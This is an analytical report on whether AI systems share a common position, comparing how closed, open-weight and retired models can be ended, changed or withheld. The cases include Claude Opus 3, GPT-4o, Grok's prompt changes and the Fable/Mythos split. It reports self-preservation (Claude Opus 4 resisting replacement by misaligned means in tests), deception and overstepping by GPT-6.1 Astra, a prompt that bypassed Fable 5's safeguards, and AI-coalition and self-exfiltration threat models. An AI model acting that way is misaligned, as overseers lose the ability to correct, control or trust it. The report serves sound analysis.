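# Whether AI systems share one position: closed models, open-weight models, short-lived agents and robots compared

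## What the question is and how an AI system's situation can be described

A company may keep an AI chatbot on its own servers and sell access to it, or publish the whole model for anyone to download. Programmers start agents, which are models with tools and a job to do, and stop them when the job ends. Other models control robots. Writers on AI risk often speak of all these systems as one party, "the AIs", and ask whether they might one day combine against humans. That question assumes the systems are in roughly the same situation, which is not obvious. A retired chatbot, a downloaded model, an agent that lasts ten minutes and a household robot may want different things from humans.

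Some people expect AI systems to form a common front because humans can switch off or alter any of them. *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that whatever unintended aim a powerful system has, it will probably do better at that aim if nobody can turn it off. If this is true of every system, they all have a stake in weakening human control. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that systems with different goals could strike a deal, because they would negotiate with one another faster and more fully than with humans. Critics object that having an off switch gives these systems little in common, since different people control each switch and a change that frees one system may do nothing for another. One person who replied to the LessWrong essay expects coalitions to form around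 closeness to human values, which would put humans and some AI systems on the same side.

Judging between these views requires describing each system's situation precisely enough to compare it with another's. Sociologists have faced the same problem with people for much longer.

### Position, as class theory describes it

Suppose a machinist, a department manager and an engineer work for the same company. All three draw a wage, and the owner can dismiss any of them. Erik Olin Wright, an American sociologist in the Marxist tradition, thought it too crude to group all such employees together as workers. In *A Framework of Class Analysis in the Marxist Tradition*, he locates people by their "rights and powers" over the resources used in production, such as land, machines, labour and skills. A person can hold some of these powers without the others. The manager hires and fires and decides on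 new technology, as a capitalist does, but cannot sell the factory and spend the proceeds. Wright calls this a "contradictory location within class relations". He thought that highly skilled employees might occupy another, since their knowledge and credentials give them control over their own work that an employer cannot easily take back. *An Agenda for Class Analysis* (2019), an essay in the journal Catalyst, lists the assets in his scheme as property, authority and skills. The three employees differ in these assets, even though they share the same employer.

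An AI system's structural position is, similarly, where it stands in relations of ownership, control and supply, whatever it believes or says about them. Wright insists that power over a piece of land is a relation to other people who might have used the land. In the same way, a model's exposure to being switched off, unlike its parameter count, is a relation between the model and the people who can switch it off, and it changes when that control passes to someone else.

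The comparison has a weak spot, because in Wright's scheme a machine is a thing over which people have rights, and it has no class location of its own. Part of his theory depends on this difference between workers and machines. He writes that workers keep some control over their own effort because they are "conscious agents, not robots". The comparison therefore borrows only Wright's method of dividing control into parts and asking who has each one. It doesn't require AI systems to be workers or a class.

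It also borrows a warning from Wright (1984), who said in *A General Framework for the Analysis of Class Structure* that he was dissatisfied with his own concept of contradictory locations. He thought it had come to depend almost wholly on domination, meaning who gives orders to whom, and that domination does not by itself set interests against each other. Parents dominate small children, but it does not follow that the two are enemies. Wright looked instead to exploitation to explain opposed interests. In exploitation, one side does well because the other does badly, and it takes part of what the other's effort produces. (The *Framework* chapter, which he wrote later, keeps contradictory locations but puts exploitation at the centre.) "Humans can switch it off" describes domination. We need a further premise to conclude that one system and its owner are in conflict, and still more premises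 to conclude that all systems with owners share a common cause.

Wright also separates three things that run together in talk of what a group "wants": the interests that follow from people's location, their awareness of those interests (which he calls class consciousness), and the unions and parties they build to pursue them. Each can exist without the next. Similarly, whether a chatbot writes that it dreads shutdown or that it does not mind, the same people can shut it down. A model that its developer will withdraw next month is in that position even if no text it has processed mentions the plan. What a system writes about its situation is evidence about its training and its prompt, and perhaps about something like belief. Experiments are needed to determine whether the situation itself affects behaviour.

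### From training to a single conversation

It is not always clear what "a system" refers to, so explaining what it would mean to end or change one requires some technical terms. The easiest way to introduce them is to follow one language model from the data centre to a chat window.

A developer starts with a very large collection of more or less random numbers and has computers adjust them against a huge body of text until the model predicts well what comes next. These adjusted numbers are the model's weights. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper from a European think tank, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. If the developer loses every copy of the file, it has lost the model.

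Before release, the developer usually trains the model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, such as helpful answers and refusals of dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is this kind of training applied to a finished model. It changes the weights and therefore the behaviour, sometimes in ways the person doing it did not intend. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safeguards.

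Running the model is inference. A computer loads the weights, takes in some text and works out how likely each possible next token is (a token is a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Write θ for the weights and c for the text so far. Each step computes

P(next token | c, θ)

and then lengthens c by one token. In an ordinary conversation c grows and θ stays exactly as it was. The context window is the limit on how long c can be. Apart from what training left in the weights, everything that can influence the model's next word has to fit inside it. At the start of c there is usually a system prompt, a block of instructions from the company that runs the service, which might give the chatbot a name, a tone of voice and a list of subjects to avoid.

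An instance is one running use of the model, consisting of θ and one particular c. A popular service runs many instances at once from the same weights, and what a user types into one does not appear in the others. An instance ends when that use ends. Some products save notes from a conversation and load them into the context of the next, but they keep the notes in a separate file and do not change the weights.

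Ordinary speech blurs these distinctions. "Deleting" an AI system can mean wiping an instance's context and memory, which happens constantly and which few people notice, or destroying every copy of the weights. Retiring a model need not involve either, since the developer ends public access but may keep the weights indefinitely. "Changing" a system is also ambiguous. A company that rewrites the system prompt alters c for new conversations and can restore the old wording within the hour. A company that fine-tunes the model produces new weights, θ′, and the old model still exists only if someone kept θ.

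### Who may run it, copy it or change it

An access regime is the set of rules and technical facts that determine who may run, copy, change or inspect a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. An API lets other people's programs send requests to a model without receiving the model itself. For questions of control, the important step is from API to downloadable access, because users then get their own copy of the model file.

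Below that step, the model is closed and its weights stay with the developer. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes governance of such a model as "wholly internal to the developer". The developer can restrict who uses the model, monitor what they do with it and withdraw a release that goes wrong. Above the step, the model is open-weight, and anyone may download, run and alter it. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can open a closed model whenever it chooses, but nobody can reverse that. Their account deserves some weight because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese developer Z.AI, releases open models itself and has no commercial reason to exaggerate how little control remains.

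Users may value open weights because the provider cannot change or withdraw them. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists this dependable base among the benefits of open weights. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. The United States government can run them on classified networks with no outside connection, without a relationship with OpenAI or an agreement about permitted uses. However, the most capable systems in AISI's evaluations have so far consistently been closed.

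The rules for using a model do not always match what is technically possible. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* notes that licences determine who can use and share a model's components. Wright distinguishes powers, which are effective control, from rights, which are powers that the state recognises and enforces. A licence can deny a user the right to retrain a model for some purpose, but a user who has the weights on their own disk still has the power to do it.

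A model that can be downloaded still depends on other things. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that making a component available is only part of giving people access to it, and that resourcing, usability and utility also matter. Resourcing limits access to the largest models most, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, they take substantial computing power and expertise to run or fine-tune. An open-weight model of that size no longer depends on its maker, but it still needs someone with a lot of expensive chips to run it.

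### Five questions for every case

Five questions can be asked about any AI system. The first four are about its exposures: how easily it can be deleted, how easily it can be modified, how vulnerable it is to a shortage of resources, and how much it depends on particular people. The fifth is what way out it has, if any.

1. Who can end it?
2. Who can change it?
3. What does it run on, and who pays?
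4. Which people does it need?
5. Can it leave, or can someone copy it elsewhere?

It is correct but nearly useless to say that "humans" can end or change an AI system, because which humans can do so, and how many copies they can reach, varies between systems. The company that hosts a closed model can alter it for all users at once, so what happens to the model depends on a single party. Anyone can alter a copy of an open-weight model, but an official correction reaches only the copies whose holders choose to install it. Control is therefore spread across thousands of parties, each able to change or delete only a fraction of the copies.

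Questions about supply are more mundane, and writers on AI risk tend to spend less time on them. Every model needs chips, electricity and storage, and a robot also needs a charged battery and working joints. The person or company paying for these may not own the weights.

Dependence between AI systems and people can run in both directions. Wright argues that exploiters are restrained by their need for the people they exploit. In his example, white settlers in South Africa relied on the labour of the people whose land they took, while settlers in North America did not, which he argues made a strategy of genocide possible there. The point applies to AI systems even if they are not victims. An owner is less likely to shut down a model that earns money every day than one whose customers have gone, though the owner could shut down either.

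The question about leaving covers two different events. People may copy a model to a new place, as they do whenever they download open weights, without the model doing anything. Or a system might copy its own weights out of its owner's reach, which the literature on AI risk calls self-exfiltration. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists self-exfiltration among the things a power-seeking system might attempt, along with interfering with shutdown, interfering with changes to its goals and gaining control of resources. The list matches four of the five questions fairly closely. The essay also argues that much of the classic case for AI risk assumes systems strong enough to take over the world very easily. Without that assumption, a system's choice whether to seek power depends on more complicated trade-offs, which will differ with what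 the system already has and what it could lose.

In this report, a system's interests are whatever would help or hinder its continuation or its goals. A company, for example, has an interest in cheap electricity, though nobody thinks the company has feelings. The definition doesn't depend on whether a system is conscious, or on whether any current system has goals beyond a tendency to steer towards some outcomes.

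A system's continued existence does not always serve its goals, though. An agent with a ten-minute job has a reason to avoid being switched off at minute five, because the job would go unfinished. Once the job is done, the agent no longer has that reason unless it has some further goal. Fine-tuning can remove a model's old goals while the model continues under the same name. Continuation can also refer to either an instance or the weights. Closing a chat window ends an instance but leaves the weights intact, while a developer could destroy an old set of weights months after the last instance had finished its work. Anyone who claims that AI systems have a common interest in survival has to specify whether the instance, the weights or the goals are supposed to survive.

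## A closed model retired by its maker: Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o

Retiring a model stops its instances but may leave its weights untouched, so retirement is a useful test of what survival could mean for an AI system. The best-documented case so far is Claude Opus 3, which the American AI company Anthropic released in March 2024 and retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic has described the steps in some detail.

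### From the notice to the newsletter

On 30 June 2025, Anthropic told developers using Opus 3 that it would retire the model in January 2026, according to the company's *Model deprecations* page. Opus 3 was now "deprecated", meaning that it still worked but Anthropic advised people to move to a newer model. Once a model retires, requests to it normally fail. Developers had a little over six months to prepare, while Anthropic's policy requires at least 60 days' notice. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, which also sell access to Claude models, set their own retirement schedules, so a model can remain available on one platform after another has retired it.

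On 4 November 2025, four months into the notice period, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it deploys for "significant internal use" from then on. The promise lasts for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It covers Opus 3, but not a model that Anthropic trains, tests and abandons without significant internal use, and the company does not define "significant". It also guarantees nothing if Anthropic goes bankrupt and someone else acquires the weights.

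Anthropic has promised only to store the weights. It hopes to make past models available again at some point but has set no date. An essay called *Model weight preservation* welcomes the precedent, then argues that the case for keeping weights as a direct help to the model is weaker than it may first seem. That is plausible if what matters is that the model runs, since nothing happens in a stored file. But storage achieves a good deal for very little money if what matters is that someone could run the model again.

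Anthropic gave four reasons for acting. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Models might also have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which the company calls its most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, a later model, Claude Opus 4, argued for its continued existence when Anthropic was going to replace it, especially with a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left none, it turned to behaviour that Anthropic calls misaligned. Because the successor's values made a difference, the result suggests that the model was not concerned only with continuing to run.

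Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use, and to record any preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. It had already tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers about its own retirement were "generally neutral". The model asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had come to value a particular model, but it did not ask for more time in service. In response, Anthropic wrote a standard interview protocol and published a support page.

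Opus 3's interview came next, and Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* quotes from it. After staff described its deployment and how users had responded, the model said it was "at peace" with its retirement and hoped its "spark" would endure in some form for future models. Asked about its preferences, it said it was interested in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. The staff suggested a blog, and it agreed.

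Opus 3's calm answers are weak evidence that it has no aversion to retirement. Anthropic trained the model, asked the questions and chose the quotations, and it acknowledges that answers can vary with the context and with how much the model trusts the interviewer. The interviews are better evidence of what Anthropic was willing to grant. The alarming answers in the fictional tests are similarly weak evidence that Opus 4 has an aversion to retirement.

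Standard access ended on 5 January, but paying subscribers to Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, could still use Opus 3, and others could apply for API access. The company also started a newsletter, Claude's Corner, to publish a weekly essay by the model for at least three months. Staff work with the model to try different prompts, then review each essay and post it by hand. They do not edit the essays and say they will rarely veto one. The arrangement is generous for retired software, but the model depends on Anthropic staff to start an instance for each essay, and the series ends when they stop.

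The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports critics' argument that retirement interviews and newsletters encourage vulnerable people to believe that chatbots are conscious, while bringing Anthropic publicity. This is a serious charge about the effect on readers, but it does not alter Opus 3's position, which would be the same if Anthropic had kept the weights and said nothing.

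Anthropic did not promise the same treatment to other models, and it has continued to retire them. The dates below come from its deprecations page and apply to the platforms it runs itself.

| Model | Notice | Retirement | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 19 December 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 62 |
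| Claude Haiku 3 | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 (scheduled) | 61 |

Opus 4, the model in the shutdown tests, is on the list. It had been on sale for about a year.

### Why a new model displaces old ones

A model costs little to store, but its maker may still withdraw it because keeping it ready to answer is expensive. Its weights have to stay in the memory of costly chips even when few people use the model, and engineers have to keep its software working as the systems around it change. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models served.

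A rough formula shows why. Let n be the number of models on offer and F the capacity that each one ties up just by being available. Let T be the total number of requests and v the capacity needed to answer one. Then

total capacity needed = nF + vT

If users switch from an old model to a new one, T stays the same, but n has gone up by one.

In this invented example, a company has 100 servers and four models, A to D, with A the oldest. Each model needs 4 servers on standby, or 16 in total, and the company divides the other 84 according to demand. It then releases model E, which attracts 60% of requests. Standby now takes 20 servers, leaving 80 for answering requests.

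| Model | Share of requests before E | Servers before E | Share of requests after E | Servers after E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5% | 6.1 | 1% | 4.8 |
| B | 10% | 12.4 | 4% | 7.2 |
| C | 25% | 25 | 10% | 12 |
| D | 62.5% | 56.5 | 25% | 24 |
| E | – | – | 60% | 52 |

The four older models now use 48 servers, down from 100. Model A answers 1% of requests but occupies nearly 5% of the servers. If the company retires A and its users move to E, it will again have 84 servers for answering people. It could instead load A only on request, which would reduce F, but users would wait longer and engineers would have to build and maintain the loading system.

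Anthropic gives much the same explanation, saying that it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". This is a problem for the idea that all AI systems have a common interest in escaping human control. Anthropic's managers make the decision, but Opus 3 loses its servers to another Claude model. Taking the decision away from the managers would not add servers, and some person or system would still have to choose which models to run. More chips would ease the competition. It would also ease if a model didn't mind being shut down as long as its successors had similar values, and Opus 3's remark about its "spark" at least hints at that attitude. But that model's interests would then depend on what its successor is like, which is a separate question from who can shut it down.

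### GPT-4o and the people who wanted it back

OpenAI retired GPT-4o with much less care, at least the first time. The model came out in May 2024 and, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, staff asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

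Users protested within hours, under the hashtag #keep4o. Within a day, OpenAI gave paying customers the option of using the model again, according to Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in a post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025) that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for work had been a mistake. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the withdrawal "a miss", and that the company said it would not remove older models again without warning.

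OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026 and retired the model on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had the warmth and help with creative work that its admirers had asked for. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition, argued that the figure was skewed because free users could not select the model and the service kept switching conversations to GPT-5. The complaint has some basis, since Wu notes that Turley had confirmed the previous September that ChatGPT could move a sensitive conversation to another model whatever the user had picked. Even if the figure is accurate, 0.1% of a service with 700 million weekly users could be several hundred thousand people, though that is still a small group to weigh against the cost of a separate model.

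OpenAI set different closing dates for different versions and uses of GPT-4o. Business customers could use it inside customised chatbots until 3 April, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. In the API, OpenAI withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest, which tracked the version in ChatGPT, on 17 February, but kept selling two fixed versions from August and November 2024. Wu points out that OpenAI never issued a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o. The version that many campaigners had been talking to was therefore withdrawn first, while an older one with the same name stayed available. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that the remaining two would shut down on 14 January 2027. That gave customers three months' notice, although OpenAI promises on the same page to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown.

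*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), one of two close studies of what the protesters wanted, examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but no more likely, within the margin of error, to express grief. These were mostly users' rights, such as a paying customer's right to pick a model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people angry enough to post under a hashtag are not typical users.

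Wu collected far more, 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts over eight months, and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o. Only 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes publishing the weights. Another 12% made claims about rights and welfare, but that category covers both humans and AI, so it doesn't measure how many people were protesting for the model's own sake. Wu has not finished checking how reliable the sorting is, and has not yet checked the demand categories. Even with a fair amount of sorting error, demands for access would still outnumber those for preservation or independent use.

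### What attachment bought

The campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. It also got OpenAI to promise notice before removing the model again, and OpenAI gave a little over two weeks. By February, more than 20,000 people had signed petitions against the second removal, according to The Decoder, but OpenAI went ahead with it.

The protest may even have made GPT-4o easier to replace. OpenAI used the feedback to make its newer models warmer, then cited those improvements as a reason to retire GPT-4o. This made sense for the company, since it gave most people what they had asked for without the cost of maintaining an extra model. But it shows that users' love for a model does little to protect it if its owner can train the qualities they love into another one.

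Users' attachment to GPT-4o also counted against it. OpenAI listed less emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5, and The Decoder reports that doctors had linked GPT-4o to psychotic episodes. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety problem. Such opposition could protect a system that never escaped or planned to gain protection, though it did not protect GPT-4o for long.

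Users also differed on whether a companion depended on GPT-4o's weights. One person in Lai's study insisted that her companion could not exist on another model: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." But Sources reports that Brandie, a teacher in Texas, moved the memories of her companion, Daniel, to Claude. She cancelled her $20 subscription and paid $130 for Anthropic's most expensive plan. She had saved a file of text that another company's model could load into its context. If Daniel survived, he did so without GPT-4o's weights, and his survival brought money to a competitor. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes other users building their own versions of the model before its retirement in February.

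It is unclear what will happen to those weights now. Neither OpenAI's January notice nor its deprecations page mentions keeping them. When the company retired the older GPT-4 in 2025, Altman wrote that it would keep the weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians, as LatestLY reported. His post covered only that model and was not a general policy. A developer on OpenAI's forum, in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, has asked the company to publish one. According to the deprecations page, some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity. Versions that customers have fine-tuned will shut down together with the original.

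### When someone wants the weights gone

Regulators have occasionally required companies to delete models, which goes further than retiring them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, over its use of customers' pictures for face recognition. The company had to delete the pictures and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. In 2022 the Commission reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app for children had collected their data without proper parental consent. Deleting only the data would have left each company with software already trained on it.

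Newspapers and authors have raised the same possibility for much larger models. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of GPT models that incorporated its articles. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 required the company to destroy its pirated copies of books, but not any model. Still, a promise to preserve weights does not bind a court, so people outside Anthropic could also end Opus 3 for good.

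Some people think Anthropic should not have made the promise. *On model weight preservation*, an essay on Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström's blog, describes a case in which the company discovers after release that a model can help build biological weapons or improve itself. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, since someone could steal them or the model could copy itself to outside computers. The published commitment has no exception for this. A reader replied that the company could study such a model offline in a secure facility for a limited time, then delete it. That would address much of the worry about theft but would still break the commitment as written.

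The essay also rejects the safety argument for preservation. It argues that if people adopt a policy because they fear how an AI system will react to the alternative, they should never have deployed that system. This is a hasty objection to storing a file. Anthropic has other reasons to keep old weights, and taking a small precaution against bad behaviour does not commit anyone to giving in on larger matters. But the essay is right that preserving a dangerous model has a downside, and that the people who control it may need to destroy every copy. They can't do that once strangers have downloaded the weights.

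## Closed models altered, split or withheld by their owners: Grok, Claude Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra

The owner of a closed model can rewrite its instructions overnight, train it to behave differently or offer it in two versions with different limits, even while it is being sold. The owner can also withhold a finished model. xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have each done at least one of these since the spring of 2025.

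### Three depths of change

An owner can change the text a model reads, the weights that process the text, or the base model it was built from. The first and longest stage of training produces the base model, before the developer teaches it to act as an assistant.

| What the owner changes | Main cost | How fast it acts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Staff time and a few extra tokens per request | Minutes to hours | Restore the old text |
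| Weights, through further training | Examples, computing and testing | Days to months | Go back to a saved copy |
| Base model, by training a new one | A very large amount of computing | Months or longer | Serve the old model again, if its weights and enough servers remain |

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the price of Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models, as $10 per million input tokens. At that rate, a company that added 1,000 tokens of instructions to each of a million requests would pay $10,000 for the extra text. If the service can reuse text it has already processed, at the $0.25 per million tokens that tbreak lists, the company would pay $250. Instructions can have a lot of influence for that money. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that "a single sentence can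 fundamentally change" how chatbots respond to people.

Further training alters the weights themselves, so the new behaviour no longer depends on a reminder at the start of every conversation. A common rule of thumb for the number of calculations in a training run is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For an invented model with 100 billion weights, 100 million tokens of new examples would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ calculations. Training its base from nothing on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴, or 100,000 times as many. Real companies often spend far more on the later stages than this suggests, because they have the model attempt tasks many times and reward the better attempts.

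Training in the opposite direction would probably produce a third set of weights, so a developer that wants the original back needs a saved copy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 mentions that the company takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in training.

Building a new base model takes the most work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model, released in September 2026, as combining years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Although this is the most drastic change, it leaves the old weights intact. The company puts a different model behind a familiar name, and the old one is at risk only in the way Opus 3 and GPT-4o were, because the company needs the servers for the new model.

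### Grok and its instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes a chatbot called Grok that answers people in public on his social network, X. Several of its most notorious episodes in 2025 came from changes to its instructions.

In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to almost anything, including a video of a cat drinking water. According to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, xAI said someone had modified the system prompt in violation of its policies. If so, a person with access to the prompt could change what Grok told everyone on X without xAI's approval.

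xAI itself made the changes in July. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and the company gave it new instructions to assume that some media information was biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

After xAI made an update late on 7 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. In an apology reproduced by The Post Millennial, the company said that old code had left Grok susceptible for 16 hours to the content of users' posts, including extremist ones. According to The Decoder, Grok's instructions led it to mirror the tone and context of posts on X and told it not to shy away from politically incorrect statements.

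xAI paused its replies, removed the code and published a new system prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", so it could make the repair without retraining anything. But it did not go back to the instructions of the spring. The new prompt still told Grok to assume that the media were biased, and now to assume the same of posts on X.

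The repair also couldn't remove what people had already posted about the episode. When users asked a newer model, Grok 4, for its surname, it searched the web, found a meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and gave that name as its answer. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes xAI's explanation of both problems and the line it added to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own "independent analysis". An owner can apparently influence a model's answers without asking for it. Nothing in the earlier prompt had told Grok 4 to consult Musk, as The Decoder points out, and Willison thought it most likely that the model had information about who owned xAI and treated the owner's views as a guide.

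*The New York Times* tried to measure how far the instructions had moved Grok's politics. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, with the system prompts that xAI had written at different times. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the results that FlowingData (2025) quotes.

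Swapping the prompts is a good way to isolate their effect. It is a weaker guide to what people on X saw, because few of them ask survey questions and the API test left out the surrounding posts that did so much damage on 7 July. The test also could not detect changes that xAI made through training.

Musk seems to have had more control over Grok's individual answers than over its politics as a whole. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his own concerns, as WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts. But in July he was still complaining that Grok was too "woke", and a prompt that pushed its economic answers towards his views had coincided with a leftward move on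 abortion. He also talked of a version of Grok that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", apparently to supply better training material, which suggests that a few lines of prompt text were not enough to change its politics.

His overnight fixes may not have reached everyone who used the model, because xAI had a separate version for businesses, which The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok".

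### One set of weights, two names

Anthropic has officially split its models in this way. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the two shared the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, and the system card describes them as "sharing identical model weights".

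The difference lies mostly in the safeguards around the model. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. If someone asks Fable 5 to build a chain of software exploits, a classifier should block the request and pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that gets past them will more often produce harmless content than dangerous content. It relaxes some of these blocks for approved users of Mythos. None of this requires changing the weights, so classifiers give the owner another means of control besides the three depths of change.

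Two sets of access rules therefore apply to the same weights. Anyone with a suitable account may use Fable 5.1, but direct access to Mythos 5.1 requires vetting. According to the system card, the company relaxes biology safeguards through one verification programme and plans to relax cybersecurity safeguards through another. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for weaknesses, also runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every enterprise customer, including those without direct access to the model.

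Destroying every copy of the weights that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share would end both, but if Anthropic closed only the Mythos programme, Fable would continue. It would be hard to say that "the model" had lost anything from that closure, although some of its instances would have lost the only people allowed to use them. Whether AI systems have a common interest in fewer restrictions therefore depends on whether "system" means the model, each version of it or each instance. Fable's instances might gain from losing some restrictions, but Anthropic has already relaxed those restrictions for Mythos.

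### Why Fable 5 went offline for 18 days

Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that the Commerce Department sent it. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States.

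Anthropic shut off both models for everyone worldwide that night, even though the government's order did not bar Americans. It did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality at login.

Anthropic is the main source for the government's reasons, and it had a commercial motive to make them look weak. It said the letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the dispute ended, traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

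The company tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. This would mean the technique gave an attacker nothing new. The company's account is more credible than an ordinary company denial because Amazon and the government both had the evidence and could have contradicted it. But it doesn't show whether officials were worried about this technique or about what someone might find next.

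Anthropic complied, objected in public and trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations it was willing to trust, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. The controls ended on 30 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The gap lasted about 18 days, which the title of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds down.

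The government had the power to make Fable 5's owner stop serving it, and used that power within a single evening. Nobody deleted or retrained the model while it was unavailable. Anthropic's other models and GPT-5.5 stayed available, and Fable's customers presumably switched to some of them. Although these models were subject to the same government, they did not have the same problem that June, and a competitor's model may have benefited from Fable's absence.

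### GPT-6.1 Astra, which never went on sale

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks.

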